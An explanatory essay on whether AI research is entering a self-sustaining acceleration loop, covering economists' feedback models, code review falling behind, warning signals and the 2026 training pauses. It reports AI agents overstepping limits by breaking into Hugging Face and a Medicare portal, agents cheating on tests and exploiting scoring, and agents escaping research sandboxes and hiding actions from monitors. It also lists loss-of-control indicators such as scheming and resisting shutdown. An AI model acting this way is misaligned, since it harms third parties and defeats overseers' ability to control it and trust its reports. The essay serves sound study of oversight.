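The acceleration is clear only if the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, someone could still argue for one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change. People outside the companies may therefore see a steady trend for some time after research has sped up.

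METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, the kind Claude does best. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Still, this is better evidence than a staff survey, and it came sooner than many people expected. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

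But a doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without those additions.

### How economists model the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to measure this directly. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed. In the growth equation introduced earlier, it would if r is above one. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people disagree about what it means. According to METR, some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

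Their loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the loop's feedback gain. With invented elasticities of 2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the gain is 0.8, which is below 1, so the loop doesn't sustain itself.

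Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research effort from two growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a model needs about a third as much computing power to reach the same ability as a year earlier. The staff and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled each year. In the long run, then, 1% more research effort has accompanied about 1% more efficiency, which makes the first elasticity about one.

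Next they relate capability to efficiency. One extra point on the Epoch index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Because the return to research is about one, getting those algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

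Nobody has measured how much each point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff estimated that they each produced about four times as much with AI as without it. If total research effort had grown fourfold as a result, each point would have added about 9%. The gain would then be about 0.6, which would more than double the effect of any outside push but would not sustain growth. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

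This conclusion is fragile. A more recent estimate, which covers more of the development process, has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If research effort still triples each year, the gain changes as follows:

| Increase in research effort due to AI over the 16 points | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
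| 4-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The only figure above one depends on two generous assumptions. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the gain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So the evidence favours a gain below one, but only weakly.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

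Data from one company may also miss part of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. In its model, this can begin before any acceleration is visible.

### The dispute over computing power

The gain could fall as AI takes over more of the research. If the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the computing power for their experiments, each additional researcher may contribute less. This effect could be large because, by one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

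Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns even without more hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. More labour can get more out of the same computers if researchers can learn enough from small models, but experiments will need more computing power with each generation if ideas have to be tested at full size before anyone can trust them.

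Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues strengthens the case for a bottleneck. They found that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones, so some of the progress seems to depend on having more computing power to use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect on capability until T rises too. If AI research worked this way, even brilliant automated researchers would soon need new data centres to make further progress.

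METR's November report is evidence against an immediate bottleneck. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The supply of computing power can also grow. Companies earn more money from more capable models and can spend it on more chips. This slower loop could push the total gain above one even if the research loop's gain stayed at 0.6. But the slower loop depends on factories, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

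AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI keeps making one of them cheaper. The total cost can't fall by more than half, however good AI becomes at that step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop can sustain itself for a while and then stall unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

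The acceleration could also remain narrow. To speed up its own development, AI needs to be good at finding better algorithms, and the results of that work are fairly easy to check. It may improve quickly at this and at mathematics or software, but slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. This would limit the economic effects, though a system can be hard to control without being good at everything.

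### A large speed-up without a self-sustaining loop

AI could advance very quickly even with a gain below one. Take λ = 0.7 and β = 1 in the model of research described earlier, so that λ/β is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Suppose algorithms had been getting three times as efficient each year when AI took over all the research and made it ten times as fast. If computing power stays fixed from then on, their efficiency after t years, starting from one, is

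A = (1 + 3.3t)^(10/3)

Progress starts to slow immediately, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce. Even so, the first six months bring almost three years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the first year brings more than four. The pace returns to its old level after about 2.7 years, by which time algorithms have made seven years' worth of progress.

The total gain depends heavily on the size of the first jump. If AI makes research only twice as fast, the pace returns to its old level after a year and a half, and the total gain is about seven months. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore much less alarming if the doubling is a one-time jump than if it is an early stage of a speedup that keeps growing.

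This is why the share of work that AI does still matters, though it is weak evidence about whether the loop sustains itself. By Amdahl's law, the part of the work that AI can't do limits the size of the jump, so most of the jump could come at the end, as AI takes over the last few tasks.

### Which measurements would help

The most useful missing figure is how much one extra point of capability adds to research effort. A company could estimate it by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and comparing their progress. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the effect was approaching 15%.

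Companies could test for a computing bottleneck in a similar way, by giving teams randomly different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers say that doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, computing power is probably already the bottleneck. But these answers would have the same weaknesses as other staff surveys.

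Applying the 15% threshold also requires better data. Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain for models since 2024, and no public data show how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not sufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that almost all of this evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

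Some of the missing data already exist. Anthropic gave METR figures on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the methods behind the speed-up, but much less so about publishing a single number for the strength of the loop, because competitors could learn little from it about how to make the loop stronger.

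## Can oversight keep pace, and would a threshold be seen in time?

People could pass the point of no return with AI years before anything goes visibly wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues this in a podcast that Gardels describes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Russell uses "loss-of-control transition" to mean the moment when people no longer have a say in what happens. An earlier transition comes when the time left until that moment becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Russell thinks this earlier transition is much harder to notice, and says most people he talks to believe it has already happened.

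Suppose loss of control is 15 years away and solving the control problem takes ten years of work, leaving a five-year margin. If the work goes ahead at full pace, both numbers fall by one each year and the margin stays the same. If nobody does the work, the margin is gone after five years, when loss of control is still ten years away. The margin could also disappear overnight, with no other visible change that day, if a breakthrough in AI research cut the 15 years to eight.

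Nobody knows either number, so the opinions Russell has heard are weak evidence that the margin is gone. But people can measure whether they are keeping up with the work AI produces now and how quickly they notice when something goes wrong.

### Code that nobody reads

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks first. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. At those rates, the number of pull requests doubles about every eight months and the number of reviewers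 about every 23.

The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. In the model of a limited response, careful human review had reached its maximum, U.

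None of this visibly damaged the code. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects and code that has become hard to maintain. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so most firms have probably seen less growth.

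Whether oversight kept pace at this company depends on how well AI reviewers replace people. Evidence from reviews of scientific papers suggests they are useful but too alike. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Three reviewers who each miss a fifth of the serious errors would together miss less than 1% if their misses were independent, but still a fifth if they all had the same blind spots.

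### Automated safety research

AI can also speed up the search for ways to make AI safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. They shared their results and continued for up to two days. The best methods reduced all ten faults, did better on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

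Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Even so, this capacity to respond to faults grows as AI improves. In a separate test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on a safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

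However, the agents could make progress only because someone had already built tests for these faults. Chen and colleagues expect some future faults to have no test, because weaker models never showed them clearly. Others may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. On one chip, a half-hour experiment can run 48 times a day, but a three-day experiment only ten times a month. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, Russell's margin could shrink even while safety research speeds up.

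The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8 also made the final judgement on suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that a different model would have caught.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents give real figures for response delay. In June 2026, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table counts days from the start of each break-in, using Australian dates for Medicare.

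| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in starts | 11 July | 19 June |
| Owner of the system knows | by 13 July (2 days) | 11 September (84 days) |
| OpenAI knows | 20 July (9 days) | by 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI notifies the owner | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Public knows | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

Hugging Face responded quickly, partly because it used AI itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to an open model it could run itself. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days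 after detecting it.

OpenAI took longer, although it had received warnings. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity by its agents, after which on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected system offline, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted the company that day but realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

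Outside experts have examined only part of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes both alerts and the week OpenAI took to make the connection.

In the Medicare case, much of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the timeline using documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, but took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach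 nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

Such delays matter more when the process grows faster. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 83 days. By the delay limit given earlier, a mild response can tolerate a delay that long, but a forceful one can't. An attack moves much faster. By Willison's account, the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI took more than 16 times as long to recognise the agents as its own.

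Neither break-in was a runaway process. Hugging Face removed its intruders, and OpenAI found no sign of lasting access to the Medicare portal. The delays show how much time a self-reinforcing process might have had. They may also make detection look better than it is, because they can be measured only for incidents that were discovered.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Some systems show a warning sign before they tip. As such a system approaches a tipping point, the force that pulls it back to its resting state weakens, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

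Let x be the system's distance from its resting state. Suppose that each month it keeps a fraction φ of that distance and also receives a random shock:

x(next month) = φ × x(this month) + shock

If the shocks are independent and have variance σ², the variance of x settles at a value V that satisfies V = φ²V + σ². Therefore

V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

and the correlation between one month and the next, called the autocorrelation, is φ. With φ = 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after a month and the variance is 1.3σ². With φ = 0.9, this takes 6.6 months and the variance is 5.3σ². With φ = 0.99, it takes 69 months and the variance is 50σ². The same shocks thus cause larger fluctuations that last longer, and people can detect this just by watching.

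But the warning may come late. In the earlier model with two stable states, the lower state vanishes at a pressure of 0.385. At a pressure of 0.3, more than three-quarters of the way there, the system takes 2.3 times as long to recover as with no pressure. At 0.38, it takes about ten times as long.

In a 2009 review in *Nature*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues reported critical slowing down in many mathematical models and in records of eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed. By comparing the lake with a nearby one they left alone, they saw warning signs more than a year before the change was complete.

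The lake is better evidence than the ancient climate records, because researchers chose those records knowing that a shift had followed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that choosing records this way can produce false signals, because when a stable system tips purely by chance, its last movements before tipping can look like critical slowing down.

The signal can also be missing. A large shock can tip a system that was recovering quickly, and if the pressure rises fast, the system may tip before people have enough readings. In a slow system, each reading also largely repeats the one before. If the correlation between consecutive readings is φ = 0.9, 100 monthly readings estimate the variance about as precisely as ten independent ones. Larger shocks can also cause false alarms, because they increase the variance even if the system recovers as fast as ever.

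Scientists disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation shows such a warning sign. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so researchers use longer records of sea temperature and salinity as proxies. In 2021 Niklas Boers found signs of critical slowing down in several of these proxies. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea temperatures that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

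Critics replied that the temperature record may not reflect the circulation well, and that measurement methods had changed. Older records come from fewer ships and contain more random error, which hides some of the autocorrelation. As the measurements improved, the measured autocorrelation could have risen without any change in the ocean. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and others applied the Ditlevsens' approach to different data and obtained dates from 2050 to 8065. The circulation may still be weakening, but researchers can't use this method to predict when it will collapse.

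### Would AI give such a signal?

AI research doesn't return to a resting state, but its feedback gain g plays a similar role to φ. After a one-off push, each round retains a fraction g of the previous round's extra progress. The extra progress halves in 1.4 rounds if the gain is 0.6, and in 6.6 rounds if the gain is 0.9. The neutron count in Fermi's pile also took longer to level off as the pile approached the threshold. But Fermi could count huge numbers of neutrons and repeat the measurement whenever he liked. An AI company produces only a few major models a year, far too few to estimate a variance, and each uses different methods and more computing power than the last.

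Oversight may give a clearer signal, because queues also slow down near their limit. Suppose reviewers can check 100 changes a day, and both arrivals and checking times vary at random. If n changes arrive each day, a standard formula gives an average of 1/(100 − n) days from a change's arrival to the end of its check. That is a tenth of a day for 90 arrivals and a full day for 99, so delays rise sharply before capacity runs out.

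This works only if reviewers keep checking with the same care. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviews took only about 12% longer on average after a developer started using AI. The load on each reviewer doubled over the whole period, and reviewers approved many more changes without comment. Managers who watched only review times would have missed most of the strain.

### A gauge beyond its range

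METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, has become unreliable for the most capable models. METR doesn't trust estimates above about 16 hours from its current tasks.

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest estimate is slightly below Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, and the highest is more than four doublings above it, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust.

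The time horizon failed in two of the ways that proxies fail under Goodhart's law. The model's abilities exceeded the range in which the test worked, and the model exploited the scoring. Both problems are likely to get worse as models improve, so the test may fail when people most need to know how capable a model is.

METR could add longer tasks, but a 270-hour task takes a person almost seven working weeks. If two people each did 50 such tasks to establish how long they take, the work would total about 13 person-years. Reporting how often models cheat would take much less work, and a rising rate would itself be a warning.

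### Warning levels for loss of control

Instead of measuring capability, people can watch for dangerous behaviour. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people don't want
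- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes failure or harm in new situations
- gradually drifting away from the intended behaviour

According to the report, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or in real use. The warning level depends on where and how often they appear. At Level 1 they appear only in research, at Level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 in a consistent pattern of such incidents. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

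Unlike critical slowing down, this method doesn't require a long series of measurements. Even one well-documented incident can be informative. The levels are hard to apply, though. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed another company, which suggests Level 4. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may miss early warnings or raise the alarm over events that fall short of it.

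The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. If use doubles, incidents may double even if each system is as safe as before. Incidents per million tasks would be a more informative measure, provided companies reported incidents promptly. The public count would not have included the Medicare breach for 97 days.

None of the seven indicators would detect Russell's earlier transition, because they measure how AI systems behave, and that transition also depends on how fast people learn to control them. A more relevant measure would be how long developers take to fix a newly discovered fault. If a fix takes eight months and a new model with its own faults arrives every four, developers will fall behind unless they work on several models at once. Another useful measure would be how much of AI's work nobody checks. Many companies probably have that figure in their records, as did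 the software company that gave He and colleagues access to its own.

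## Can a crossing be reversed, and when is it best to act?

Russell argues that people can lose control of AI years before anything visible happens. If so, the day an AI system takes over is too late a date to plan around. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) proposes using the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly.

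He gives three examples. In the first, a developer still has its superhuman AI system contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and other developers will release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown, even though safety is falling behind. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, but public debate has become so tribal that warnings no longer reach governments or AI companies.

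In the money and persuasion examples, the obstacle is mainly political, and political will can come back, for instance after a serious accident. "No return" may therefore be too strong a term for these cases.

Critics also object that the date depends on what people are able to do. One compared the question to asking when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball, which nobody can answer without knowing how strong the net is. In the earlier model of a limited response, people who double their capacity gain one more doubling time to act. Kokotajlo accepts this and says he always meant the date to be relative to a particular group.

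The same critic thought that influence over AI normally fades gradually, so a single date is at best a rough approximation. In his post, Kokotajlo had mentioned, but only as something to keep in mind, that this was possible and that the loss might have begun years ago.

Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds despite the objection, because people can plan with a rate instead of a date. Suppose a group's influence shrinks by a quarter every year. A project that takes four years to take effect then has to be about three times as effective as one that works immediately. This is close to his conclusion that long career plans are a bad idea if little time is left.

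### Ozone, gene drives and mirror bacteria

How late people can act depends a good deal on the technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been in use for over 40 years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these chemicals would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries have since phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it covers. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly 80 years after the treaty.

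People could act this late because CFCs don't make more of themselves. Fairly few companies produced them, and chemists found substitutes. When factories in eastern China apparently started making one of the banned chemicals again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions soon fell.

A gene drive does make more of itself. Animals normally pass a given copy of a gene to half of their offspring, but a gene drive can copy itself onto the matching chromosome and so reach more than half. Researchers hope to use such drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Let c be the chance that the drive copies itself, and w the number of offspring its carriers have relative to other animals. While the drive is rare, the number of copies grows each generation by a factor of

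w(1 + c)

With c = 0.9 and w = 0.8, the factor is 1.52, so the drive becomes about 66 times as common in ten generations even though it harms its carriers. A few escaped animals could be enough to start the spread.

In 2018, Charleston Noble and colleagues modelled such drives and the resistance that wild populations evolve to them. Resistance would keep a drive from taking over a large population completely. But even the least effective designs then reported would probably invade from a small release and reach neighbouring populations with very little migration. A drive released in a field trial could therefore spread well beyond the site, even if researchers meant to contain it.

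Other designs spread only above a set frequency. They work by making animals with one copy of the drive do worse than animals with two copies or none. Suppose animals without the drive have a fitness of 1, those with one copy 0.5 and those with two copies 0.9. The drive then spreads only if its share of the gene copies is above

(1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.56

A few escaped animals have no lasting effect, because their descendants mostly carry one copy and die out. People can also reverse a release by adding normal animals until the share falls below 56%. If all 1,000 animals in a population carry two copies, a little over 800 normal ones are enough. The drawback is that these designs need large releases and work only locally. Noble and colleagues thought self-spreading drives were best suited to projects such as malaria prevention, where people want to affect the whole species.

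Scientists have urged restraint on mirror bacteria before any exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* in December 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses that attack bacteria couldn't infect it. It could then spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would be able to remove it.

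Adamala and her colleagues thought it would take at least a decade to create a mirror bacterium. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence shows that mirror life would be safe. Some nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could digest them, though some people doubt it would find enough food. Little would be lost by holding back, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without living mirror cells. Several people who signed the warning had worked towards mirror cells, but no industry or customers depended on such cells yet.

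AI has something in common with each of these technologies. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, although its customers may object. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days because of complaints, and retired it only in February 2026. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them, but they don't copy themselves. A system that copied itself onto other people's computers would be more like a gene drive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet in this way. His job means he knows the systems well, but he gives no calculation for this estimate.

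### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. But later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power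 needed to run the models it covers. In July OpenAI had taken nine days to recognise its own agents. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

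OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it has since dealt with these flaws. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

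Also in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it in internal tests. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, without citing an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

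So AI companies can still pause training of their most capable models and find real faults during a pause. This is evidence against the view that competition has already made any pause impossible. But the companies kept the models they had, so they only postponed further growth briefly and did not reverse any. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and by 27% in six weeks.

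A pause by one company also can't delay the field by more than that company's lead. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. A six-week pause by the leader would delay the first dangerous system by six weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would build it first. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, even a long pause by every American company would gain a year at most unless China slowed down too.

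The arithmetic holds only if rivals carry on as before, but they might join the pause, or speed up to win the leader's customers. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Calls to slow down together

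In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They want these tools because none exist today and each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

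Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his estimate of the lead over China, gaining two years would require either Chinese cooperation or measures that widen the lead, such as the chip export controls he also supports.

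Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. President Trump soon rejected the idea and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps may improve oversight, but they don't oblige anyone to slow down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's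 essay.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed what such a law might contain. One of his ideas is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in more detail. During this period, developers couldn't use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. This would set a minimum generation time, so even if AI systems could build their successors in a week, there could be only about four to six generations a year. But the waiting period wouldn't limit how much better each generation was, so he also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

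OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. They suggest setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but developers can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, for example through reinforcement learning. A law that limited only perplexity would give them a reason to do this, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside it would matter a great deal.

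Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, the disagreement is about whether governments can enforce one. Otherwise, it is about whether careful developers can make AI safe without stopping. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts that they can more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also says that AI companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised. That would make it harder to check whether anyone was keeping to a joint slowdown.

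### Acting before the effects are known

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when many people called for one, would have made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act independently, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

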